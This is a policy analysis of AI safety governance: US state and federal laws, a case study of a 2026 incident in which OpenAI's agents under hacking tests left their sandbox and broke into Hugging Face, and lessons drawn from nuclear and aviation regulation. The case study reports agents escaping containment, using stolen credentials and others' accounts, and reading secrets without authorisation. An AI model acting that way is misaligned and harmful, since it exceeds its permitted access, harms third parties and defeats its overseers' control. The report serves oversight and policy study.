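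Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, think states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to deal with national security. They would like states to pass information to people who can use it, but some state laws make this harder. New York's office can share incident reports and summaries of a developer's internal risks with other government bodies. California's and Illinois's laws expressly allow officials to share incident reports but give no similar permission for the summaries, which may hold the earliest signs of a dangerous model.

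The federal government has more expertise but not much more money. NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) lists the testing centre's current funding as $11.0 million, though other sources give $10 million, and shows a planned increase to $28.0 million in the 2027 financial year. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in January that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources", according to FedScoop (2026). The $28.0 million would pay for 80 technical staff if none of it were spent on computing.

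The bills in Congress would give federal staff new tasks. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre, and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Placing five evaluators at each of ten companies would take 50 people, while $11.0 million pays for 31. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would have independent organisations do the testing, so the government would need fewer staff, but the work would still take at least as many experts overall.

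### One standard or several trials

A large company can manage three similar laws, but nothing keeps them similar, and this is the best argument for a single standard. New York's office can add reporting requirements through its own rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. If California raised its computing threshold and Illinois did not, the two laws would no longer cover the same models. A federal ceiling would prevent such drift. One federal authority could also bring scarce testers together and use classified information that a state office would probably never see. Trump also argues that a clutter of state rules could slow the United States down and cause it to lose its lead over China.

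Supporters of state laws can point out that Congress has done very little. When the Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 in July 2026, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling to, the Daily Herald reported. Even if a federal bill passed, it might take a long time to help. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if that happened in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, six months after Illinois's first audit duties. A federal ceiling that took effect at once would leave a gap until the federal rules began, while a floor would let the state laws keep working during that time.

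The states also try out rules, and federal legislators have already used some of their ideas. The June draft adopted California's 15-day deadline and went further than Illinois on audits. It also changed some of the states' rules. It would have required developers to report some incidents before anyone was hurt, but it left out the states' category for models that deceive their developers.

So far, though, Congress has had the states' wording to copy but hardly any results to learn from. California's first annual summary of safety incidents is due from January 2027, New York's from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. Copying also reduces what can be learned from the state laws, because three states using the same definition are testing only one idea. The laws can also share gaps. All three define a critical safety incident identically, and Arnold and Llerena conclude that the July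 2026 Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside all of them. The differences between the laws are more useful, because by 2029 it should be possible to compare developers' reports to California with their reports to states that allow only 72 hours, and to see whether Illinois's auditors found anything that the other states missed.

A floor would preserve these trials but save companies less work, since they would still have to satisfy the strictest state. Courts would also have to decide which law is more protective. A 72-hour deadline is plainly stricter than a 15-day one, but other comparisons are harder. If a federal law required two audits a year and let companies keep them secret, while Illinois required one and made companies publish a redacted copy, a court could reasonably favour either. Companies might face years of uncertainty while judges compared the laws.

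### Where layers come into it

Most of this dispute is about how many authorities should run the same layers of governance. The three state laws combine model-level governance, such as the report on each new model, with entity governance, such as internal safety procedures and protection for whistleblowers. The federal bills cover many of the same subjects. One federal office could replace the three state offices without removing a layer, if it did the same work.

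The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing many rules on both AI models and AI systems without replacing them with federal ones, so parts of both layers would have disappeared for years. The June draft would instead have given the federal government control over how companies develop models, while still letting states regulate how people sell and use AI products.

That division is less clear in practice. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that a state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive, but a law that required companies to change how they train or test the underlying model might not. Courts would have to draw the boundary between the model layer and the system layer, and that boundary would determine which remedies a state could use to make chatbots safer.

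Audits could also become a substantial new part of governance. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and independent, but the June draft would have gone further by setting up a federal system to license and oversee them. Officials would have had to write standards for auditors and check their work before the first audit, and large developers would have needed a licensed auditor within a year of the draft becoming law. Virginia's legislature considered licensing auditors in 2026 but chose the slower, cheaper course of telling a commission to study the idea, which is close to the early preparation that Goemans and colleagues recommend.

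Several authorities want AI developers to be audited at nearly the same time. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, a year before Illinois's audit requirement begins. If each authority required its own audit, the same few specialists would have to examine the same companies repeatedly. Illinois's law could avoid some of this duplication. Davis Wright Tremaine explains that developers can comply through an equivalent federal standard, but only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

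## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: a failure before the layers were ready

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, AI agents built on those models left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts more than a million AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public models or datasets, and the known damage was small. But few AI rules covered internal testing, so the breach shows how companies and authorities coped with something legislators had barely planned for.

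### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's staff noticed the breach first and made it public on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack that same day without realising that its own models had carried it out. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI's staff realised that both companies were investigating the same event.

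| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert reaches OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 11 July | Agents first run their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the breach to its own tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part |
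| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

The public therefore heard from the victim five days after the agents got into its servers, and from OpenAI after ten.

OpenAI's staff had chances to stop the tests much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June alert. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know what another team had seen in May. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Rules about who passes on a warning and who may stop a test belong to entity governance, and testing a model's abilities would not have revealed that these rules were weak.

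An outside review covered little of this. At OpenAI's request, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour and published 91 pages on it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and June, as well as the week OpenAI took to connect the breach to its own tests.

### Why no reporting law clearly applied

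California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires reports only of critical safety incidents. An analysis from the California State Assembly lists four kinds. Three of them involve actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour. Arnold and Llerena point out that the deception must also show a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

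*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. Nobody was hurt, so the first three kinds did not apply. Opinions differ about the fourth. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. They think it would be harder to show that the breach revealed a greater risk of catastrophe. Officials would need details to judge that, but those are the details a report is meant to provide.

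New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their laws would have added nothing. The EU's AI Act generally exempts testing before release, although the European Commission later asked OpenAI for more information. California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, as KQED notes, so a victim can have a clearer duty to tell the public than the company whose models attacked it.

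The missing report on the July breach probably mattered little. If SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have had until early August to send the state a few lines, and it published more than that on 21 July. A report on the May episode might have been more useful. If a law with the same 15-day deadline had covered unauthorised internet access during tests, the state would have learned of the episode roughly a month before the breach. This assumes that the team that saw the problem would have told whoever files the reports, but its findings did not even reach the leaders handling the July incident.

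Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar failures after OpenAI did. Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is voluntary, the most open companies attract the most scrutiny, which gives the others a reason to keep quiet.

### The victim's defences

The societal resilience layer worked best. Hugging Face's monitoring software uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several alerts together revealed the attack. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and began replacing credentials. Detection and repair did not depend on OpenAI's tests or honesty, so they could work despite a blind spot at OpenAI.

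The agents still had time to do some damage despite these defences. Axios reports that they ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

Safeguards on AI models then hindered the investigation. Hugging Face wanted AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the providers of the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because their filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. But OpenAI had run the attacking agents without the safeguards it puts on public models.

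Here one layer impeded another through the kind of false alarm that the worked model left out. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on commercial models. But in this case those safeguards delayed a defender, while an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as easily.

A little preparation could have prevented the delay. OpenAI already had a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models for security work, but it admitted Hugging Face only after the breach, according to OpenAI (2026). Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one. Neither measure requires a new law or authority, and both would have been useful no matter who was behind the attack.

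### What the newer layers could have added

The breach is weaker evidence for preparing some of the other layers. System governance would barely have applied, because OpenAI was running a test, not selling a product. Cloud governance might have helped somewhat. OpenAI found that the agents had used other people's accounts on four outside services, so a provider that verified its customers' identities would have seen only the real account holder's name. Monitoring for unusual activity would have had a better chance of detecting the agents.

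Hugging Face could have used agent identifiers to find out whose agents it was dealing with, which took until 20 July to establish. But identifiers work only if the agents carry them, and agents that have left a test environment without permission may not. A list of people to call at each company that runs hacking tests might have saved more time, since OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 16 July without seeing the connection.

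### What companies and authorities did next

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose confidential information, according to Constantin. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. Its definition of a serious incident would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network, where Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets.

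The request may also have suited OpenAI commercially. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems. Kimura thinks the added costs could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections may be needed anyway. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to large developers, so this objection would be much stronger if legislators applied the new duties to smaller firms.

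California's legislative session ended ten days after the request. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set up a framework for independent AI audits. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that OpenAI had supported bills on safety assessments and auditors' standards. An auditor might have noticed that OpenAI did not monitor these tests, but audits do not change what a company has to report. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) still listed getting enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do.

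Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies. So far, most of the public evidence about this breach has come from the two companies, the outside review and the courts.

State attorneys general relied on laws that were not written for AI. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a letter from 15 states that cited consumer protection and data privacy laws. The states told OpenAI to preserve its records and to stop this kind of testing until it could show the tests were safe. The press release accuses OpenAI of having "released" the model, but the model was an internal prototype. The demand to stop also had a drawback, because a developer that cannot test a model's hacking ability will know less about which safeguards it needs.

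Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta based the case on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, and that it had already published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

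The penalty is $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size, though a court could count violations differently. Bonta's other demands matter more. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. Such an order would be a form of entity governance, but it would come long after the harm, since Bonta filed the case almost four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

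By the end of November, at least 16 states and the European Commission had questioned OpenAI or made demands of it. Much of what they wanted was probably the same. Critics of a patchwork complain about this kind of duplication, but it arose partly because no single authority had a clear duty to investigate.

### A kill switch for the wrong problem

Both companies told law enforcement about the breach. The quickest public response in Washington was the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House on 22 July. The bill would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut down or slow their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day.

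In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) argues that hype pushes legislators towards remedies like this. OpenAI's first statement described models so capable that they broke out of their test environment, so its admission was also an advertisement. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. She thinks the problem was that the company disabled its own safeguards and contained its models badly. The remedies would then be incident reports, audits of test environments, security standards and liability for harm to others. People who blame an overpowerful machine will naturally want an off switch instead. A poor choice could last for years, because rules are hard to remove once companies have adapted to them, as happened with cookie notices on websites.

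OpenAI's August account supports much of this. The company could already stop its tests, and in June its staff decided not to, so a kill switch would have helped only if somebody had recognised the danger. The government also had something close to a kill switch. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models.

But the models' abilities mattered as well as OpenAI's carelessness, because the agents exploited several flaws that nobody had known about. Klonick therefore goes too far in blaming carelessness alone. The bill also included the incident reports that Klonick wants. Klonick is mostly right that AI rules don't cover companies' internal use of models, although SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risks from that use.

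### Was this a failure of model-level governance?

Goemans and colleagues expect model-level governance to weaken because outsiders will improve released models in ways the developer did not foresee. In this breach, OpenAI's own staff were running the main model, a prototype the company never intended to release, but non-model gains still played a part. The agents most responsible had used very large amounts of computation to reason, which is an inference gain. They also pooled their work across tests that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, a systems gain that no person had designed. The breach supports the claim that models can become more capable without a better base model, and shows that this can happen before outsiders have access to them.

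In another sense, model-level governance failed. Its main tool is testing before release, and here the test itself led to the harm. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it also left off the monitoring it used for much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI made it after studying what went wrong. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed the breach as much on alignment (whether models pursue the aims people give them) as on security.

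This supports the critics of new layers. Applying OpenAI's existing monitoring to its internal tests would probably have done more good than a new system of cloud or agent governance. But OpenAI didn't do this, even though it had the means and several warnings that it should. That is a good reason to have outsiders check the company's safeguards, which would mean building up audits and other entity governance.

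California's timetable supports preparing early. When OpenAI asked for a wider law, legislators had ten days left in their session. If officials had already studied how to regulate internal testing, they might have had an amendment ready.

Yet what the laws covered mattered more than how many there were. None of the three state laws covered dangerous behaviour during testing, so a single law that did would have been more useful than all three. In the worked model, this shared gap is a common-cause failure.

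Wider coverage would take more staff. If seven developers each reported 80 incidents a year, about as many as OpenAI allegedly admitted in total, a state office would receive 560 reports. At two working days per report, reviewing them would occupy about five people full-time. Those people would need to know enough about frontier models to pick out the few reports that mattered. Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could combine less urgent cases in periodic, anonymised reports. They also warn that if reporting depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standards, a company could avoid reporting by testing less.

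## Nuclear power: a regulator that concentrated on the reactor

The AI cases are too recent to show what happens when regulators concentrate on one layer for decades, but US nuclear power is an older example. From the 1950s until 1979, federal regulators worked mainly on the design and equipment of reactors. They gave much less attention to the companies that ran the plants, the reactor operators, and the people who lived nearby. After a reactor in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, government and industry set up most of the missing layers in about two years.

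### One agency with two jobs

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. A 1954 law made commercial nuclear power possible and gave the AEC two jobs, encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. During the 1960s, critics increasingly complained that the AEC's rules on reactor safety, radiation and plant siting were too weak. By 1974, even supporters of nuclear power agreed that separate agencies should do the two jobs, according to the *History* published by the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In October 1974 President Ford signed the law that split the AEC, and the NRC opened on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025).

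The split removed a conflict of interest but changed the regulators' priorities little. The AEC and then the NRC held that a serious accident was so unlikely that emergency planning mattered less than design, safety equipment and siting, according to the *Report to the President* (1980) by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which opened in 1979. Their view was partly reasonable, because an accident stopped inside the plant harms nobody outside it. Critics of new AI governance layers similarly argue that work on the model prevents the most harm.

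An early warning came two months after the NRC opened. According to the NRC, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a lit candle to look for air leaks. The fire disabled several backup cooling systems because their cables ran close together. FEMA counted it as one of two serious events at large US reactors within four years, and noted that the plant was slow to notify outside authorities. Even so, emergency planning for areas outside nuclear plants stayed voluntary.

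### The accident at Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant, near Harrisburg. The reactor shut down automatically, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve should have closed within seconds but stuck open, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

The operators believed the valve was shut because they misread a control room light, which showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument indicated that the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that would have kept the core covered. About half the core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radioactive material, and later studies found that people nearby had received only small doses.

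President Carter appointed a 12-member commission, chaired by Dartmouth College president John Kemeny, to investigate the accident. The Kemeny Commission reported in October 1979 that the equipment was good enough for the accident to have been minor if people had not made mistakes. It also faulted the operators' training, which had not prepared them for what they saw, and the NRC standards that had allowed that training to be shallow. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

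The commission attributed part of the problem to regulators' focus on what looked like the worst accident, the sudden break of a large pipe. Such a break happens too fast for people to respond, so engineers had designed automatic systems to deal with it. The regulators had neglected small leaks, which are more likely and develop slowly. In those accidents equipment alone is not enough, and the outcome depends much more on what the operators do.

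In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that this could cause serious damage at another plant, but nobody sent Three Mile Island's operators a clear warning. OpenAI's early warnings before the Hugging Face breach stalled similarly. The Kemeny Commission also found that the utility, Metropolitan Edison, lacked the expertise and staff to run the plant properly.

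These findings correspond fairly well to the layers of AI governance. The reactor is like the model, and the control room and its operators are like the system built around the model. The utility's management falls under entity governance, and evacuation plans fall under societal resilience.

### The emergency plans on the day

No federal law required states to have a plan for a nuclear accident. From 1973 the AEC, and later the NRC, offered to help any state that wanted to write one, and from 1977 the NRC would approve a plan that contained 70 essential elements. FEMA reports that operating reactors affected 31 states, but that the NRC had approved the plans of 11 by the day of the Three Mile Island accident, and Pennsylvania was not one of them.

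The counties around Three Mile Island had prepared to evacuate people within about five miles of the plant. Two days into the accident, NRC officials recommended an evacuation out to ten miles, partly because they had misunderstood a radiation reading. The governor instead advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. County officials then had to plan for ten miles and soon for twenty. The twenty-mile area was 16 times as large as the one they had prepared for, and it contained about 650,000 people and 13 hospitals.

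A better plan already existed. In August 1976 the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had set up an 11-member task force to decide what kind of accident states should prepare for. Its report, published in December 1978, three months before the accident, recommended preparing for a range of consequences, because no single accident was the right one to plan for. Every large plant would have one zone of about ten miles, where people might have to shelter or leave, and another of about fifty miles, where officials might have to keep contaminated food and milk off the market.

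The proposal met wide resistance, and the NRC's commissioners endorsed it only in October 1979. Congress's auditors had also examined the subject. In a report dated 30 March 1979, two days after the accident began, they concluded that areas around nuclear facilities should be better prepared (NRC).

### How quickly the missing layers followed

| Step | Date | Months after the accident |
|---|---|---|
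| President gives FEMA the lead on emergency planning outside plants | December 1979 | 8 |
| Industry forms its own inspection body, INPO | December 1979 | 9 |
| NRC and FEMA issue joint criteria for emergency plans | January 1980 | 10 |
| NRC publishes its emergency-planning rule | August 1980 | 17 |
| The rule takes effect | November 1980 | 19 |
| NRC can begin to close plants over poor emergency plans | April 1981 | 24 |
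| Target date for public warning systems | July 1981 | 27 |

INPO, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, began because utility executives decided that obeying the NRC's rules did not make a plant safe. The NRC's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980), the transcript of a March meeting, records their account of the first months. INPO had a budget of $11 million for the year and 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities, and it wanted 200 by December. Its president, a retired admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, was interviewing candidates on weekends and at the airport.

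INPO had made one trial inspection and would start another the following week. Teams of six to eight people would spend a week or two at each plant, comparing its management, training, maintenance and emergency preparations with the best practice they had found elsewhere. The NRC would continue to enforce minimum standards. A utility with one site and one reactor paid INPO about $97,500 a year, and 54 of the 64 eligible members had paid.

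Insurance would give INPO more influence. The utilities were creating an insurer to help pay for replacement electricity after an accident. Starting six months after the plant shut down, it would pay $2 million a week for a year and $1 million a week for another, about $156 million in all. Members might have to contribute more after an accident, so each had a reason to care how well the others ran their plants. The executives expected that utilities would eventually need to take part in INPO to keep this insurance, although their lawyers had advised against requiring membership at the start.

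FEMA had a harder time. It opened four days after the accident, under a reorganisation planned the year before, and created a division for nuclear emergencies in February 1980. The division's ten professionals were all on loan from the NRC. The White House had asked Congress for an extra $8.9 million for FEMA's work, but Congress had not approved it by the end of June. The programme ran on about $750,000, with help from planners who usually worked on evacuating cities before a nuclear war.

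The ten staff FEMA borrowed from the NRC had come from its Office of State Programs, so they were emergency planners, not the engineers who reviewed reactor designs. Although the borrowing resembles the problem that critics of new AI governance layers predict, in which a new layer takes experts from an old one, the competition for staff was mainly within the new layer. FEMA did not know how many of the ten would agree to stay, and expected that hiring and training replacements could take six months or longer.

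States had the largest task. By June 1980 all 31 with operating reactors nearby were rewriting their plans, but only eight had submitted new ones. About 250 local governments also had to prepare. FEMA warned that having a written plan did not mean being able to carry it out, since few places had the necessary radios, radiation instruments or sirens.

The NRC's *Emergency Planning* (1980), the text of the new rule, required more than most states had in place. A new reactor could not operate unless the NRC found that the emergency plans inside and outside the plant were adequate. If the NRC found serious faults in the plans for an existing reactor, the utility and local officials had four months to correct them before it considered closing the reactor. Officials also had to be able to start warning the public promptly, and aim to finish the first warning within 15 minutes of hearing from the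 plant.

Some commenters on the draft rule complained that its timetable would produce "a hurried job, rather than an acceptable and meaningful plan". They pointed out that states had to invite bids for equipment and might wait a year for delivery. FEMA reported similar complaints from state governments. Much of the haste came from treating the subject as optional for so long.

Both the NRC and FEMA were responsible for reviewing state plans, so there was some risk that this layer would become a patchwork. The agencies agreed that FEMA would judge preparations outside the plant and the NRC would judge those inside. The NRC would then combine the two judgements and make the final decision on whether a reactor could run (NRC's *Task III.B*).

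The work done before the accident made the response much faster. If the task force had started only after the accident and taken as long as it did, it would have reported in July 1981. The final rule came ten months after the commissioners' endorsement, so on the same schedule it would have appeared in about May 1982, 21 months later than it did. People might have worked faster after an accident, but the example supports Goemans and colleagues' case for feasibility studies. It also shows the limits of such studies, since the proposal had not been put into practice when the accident happened and so did not help the people near Three Mile Island.

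### Fukushima and the shared flood

Several layers of a country's protection can fail together. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside electricity to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The running reactors shut down and the backup generators started, as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was more than twice as high as the plant's owner had prepared for.

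The owner, TEPCO, had installed different kinds of generator, which should have made a shared failure less likely. Most were cooled by seawater, but a few were cooled by air. Two of the air-cooled generators were above the flood but could not supply their reactors because water had reached the electrical equipment that distributed their power. A third survived along with its electrical equipment, and workers used it to save two reactors on higher ground. Three other reactors melted down. The worked model treated this kind of event as a common-cause failure, and at Fukushima the location of the equipment contributed to that failure as much as its type did.

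The disaster also weakened the emergency response layer outside the plant. The government had built an emergency centre about five kilometres away, but it lost power and communications and had no filters to keep out radioactive particles. Its staff had to leave within days. Officials widened the evacuation zone from three kilometres to ten and then to twenty in about a day, while people were still dealing with the earthquake and tsunami.

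The institutions also shared a weakness. Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, much as the AEC had both regulated and promoted it before 1974. TEPCO's own engineers calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres was possible, but the company did not build defences against one, and the agency did not require it to. An extra inspector who accepted the same lower estimate of the highest wave would have added little protection. Similarly, the AI safety laws of three US states use the same definition of a critical incident, so they all have the same gap.

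### Did the new rules cost too much?

After Three Mile Island the NRC hired 146 inspectors, and its budget grew considerably between 1979 and 1981, according to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*. The same article cites a 1995 study in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* which found that plants became "substantially less profitable" under the new rules, losing over 90% of the profit they could have expected. If nuclear power prevents many deaths by replacing coal, some of that loss also counts as a loss of safety.

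But the new layers were cheap. FEMA estimated that state and local governments would spend about $1 million to prepare for an accident at a typical site, or $2 million or more where many people lived nearby, and then about a tenth of that each year. At $1 million for each of the 73 licensed reactors, preparation would have cost $73 million. Adding INPO's $11 million and the $8 million that FEMA expected its programme to need in 1981 brings the total to $92 million, less than a tenth of the price of a single reactor, which cost more than $1 billion.

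Most of the expense probably came from reactor regulation, the layer that already existed. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for most of a year and ordered changes to equipment and control rooms, some of them in plants already half built. Making such changes late is expensive, so the cost objection is stronger against correcting reactor designs in a hurry than against preparing evacuation plans.

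The rules also can't explain the whole decline in construction. Utilities had begun to cancel reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected and high interest rates made large projects harder to finance. The new rules added to these troubles, and the effects of each are difficult to separate.

A cheap layer can still become very expensive if it gives someone a veto. Some commenters warned that the NRC's rule would let local governments keep a reactor closed by refusing to plan for an accident. This largely happened at Shoreham, on Long Island, where the county decided that a safe evacuation was impossible and the state supported it. The utility had spent more than $5 billion on the plant, which never entered commercial operation. Whether the rule failed there depends on whether the county was right, but in either case, settling the question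 before construction would have cost far less.

### How far the parallel goes

This history gives some support to critics of new AI governance layers. The reactor's containment worked, so the accident that exposed the missing layers did little physical harm to the public. Regulators had gained time by concentrating on the reactor, and the country then built the missing layers in about two years. An industry witness told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from US commercial plants had injured no member of the public in more than 50 years.

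Luck also played a part. FEMA wrote that the accidents at Browns Ferry and Three Mile Island had come "uncomfortably close" to causing grievous harm. The missing layers would have cost so little that they were worth adding before anyone had proved their value, even if a serious accident was unlikely. That judgement does not automatically apply to AI, because nobody has published an estimate of what the newer AI layers would cost.

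Other differences matter more. A reactor stays in one place, so officials can draw a ten-mile circle around it, put up sirens and practise an evacuation. But people can copy an open-weight model to any country, so the harm isn't confined to one area. There are also few enough reactors to inspect them all. INPO's six planned teams could have inspected the 73 licensed reactors in about 24 weeks, spending two weeks at each, whereas AI regulators face a fast-growing number of models and products.

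Reactors also change slowly. An emergency plan from 1980 would still have been useful years later, because the reactor would have been much the same. The computation used to train frontier AI models has been growing fivefold each year. At that rate, it would grow 25-fold in the two years the nuclear industry took to catch up. Such rapid growth makes waiting for an accident more dangerous with AI, but it also means detailed rules written in advance may be out of date when officials need them.

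General preparations should stay useful longer than specific ones. FEMA found that states with strong programmes for floods, storms and other emergencies were more likely to plan well for nuclear ones, and that nuclear planning helped with other disasters. For AI, this favours preparations like current contact lists, practised responses to cyberattacks and people who can investigate an incident, rather than a detailed rule for one kind of agent.

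INPO may be the hardest part to copy. The utilities mostly sold electricity in separate areas, so they lost little by sharing good ideas, and an accident at one plant threatened support for all the others. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes how the industry formed WANO, a worldwide counterpart to INPO, after the Chernobyl accident. AI developers have the same interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all, but they compete directly for customers and guard their methods.

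*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear power startups are reluctant to join INPO. Leading AI developers resemble those startups at least as much as they resemble the utilities that founded INPO in 1979, so a voluntary inspection body for AI would probably need an insurer or a regulator to make membership worthwhile.

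## Aviation: many layers under one authority

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs most of the governance layers in civil aviation. It approves the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it, the airline that operates it and the pilots who fly it. It also directs air traffic. A country can therefore have many layers of governance without a separate authority for each. But a single authority can still run short of staff or defer to the companies it regulates.

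### The FAA's approvals and their AI counterparts

A new type of airliner needs several approvals before it carries passengers. The manufacturer must first get a type certificate for the design, then a production certificate for the factory. FAA inspectors audit the factory and can find anything from debris on the floor to poorly trained staff (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024). Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

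| FAA's role | Nearest AI layer | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an aircraft's design | Model-level governance | Engineers can calculate how a wing will behave, but nobody can predict everything a model will do with new tools |
| Approving its manufacture | Entity governance of the developer | Copies of a model are identical, so inspectors have no assembly line to check |
| Certifying the airline | System governance, and entity governance of companies that deploy AI | AI products are far more numerous than airlines, and a company can launch one in a day |
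| Licensing the pilot | Agent governance | A pilot flies one aircraft at a time, but a company can run thousands of copies of an agent |
| Directing air traffic | Cloud governance | Controllers direct airliners throughout the country, but someone can run an open-weight model without a cloud provider |

Every airline flight depends on all five layers, but many AI cases would bypass some of them. Airliners are also hard to hide, so the FAA can usually keep an unapproved one on the ground.

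In aviation, anyone who makes a major change to an approved aircraft needs a further approval, even if someone else built the aircraft. AI has no such rule. An AI version would cover a company that built a powerful scaffold around someone else's model, but it would be harder to enforce because scaffolds are much easier to copy than aircraft parts.

### How the layers accumulated

In the 1920s, pilots flew at 200 to 500 feet to follow roads and railways, and fatal accidents were routine, according to a history by the FAA. Industry leaders thought aviation could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act of 1926 at their urging, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Federal Aviation Administration and Its Predecessor Agencies*.

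That act started several layers at once by requiring the Commerce Department to license pilots, certify aircraft, enforce traffic rules and run navigation aids. This is some evidence against finishing one layer before starting another, although the industry was small and had asked for the rules.

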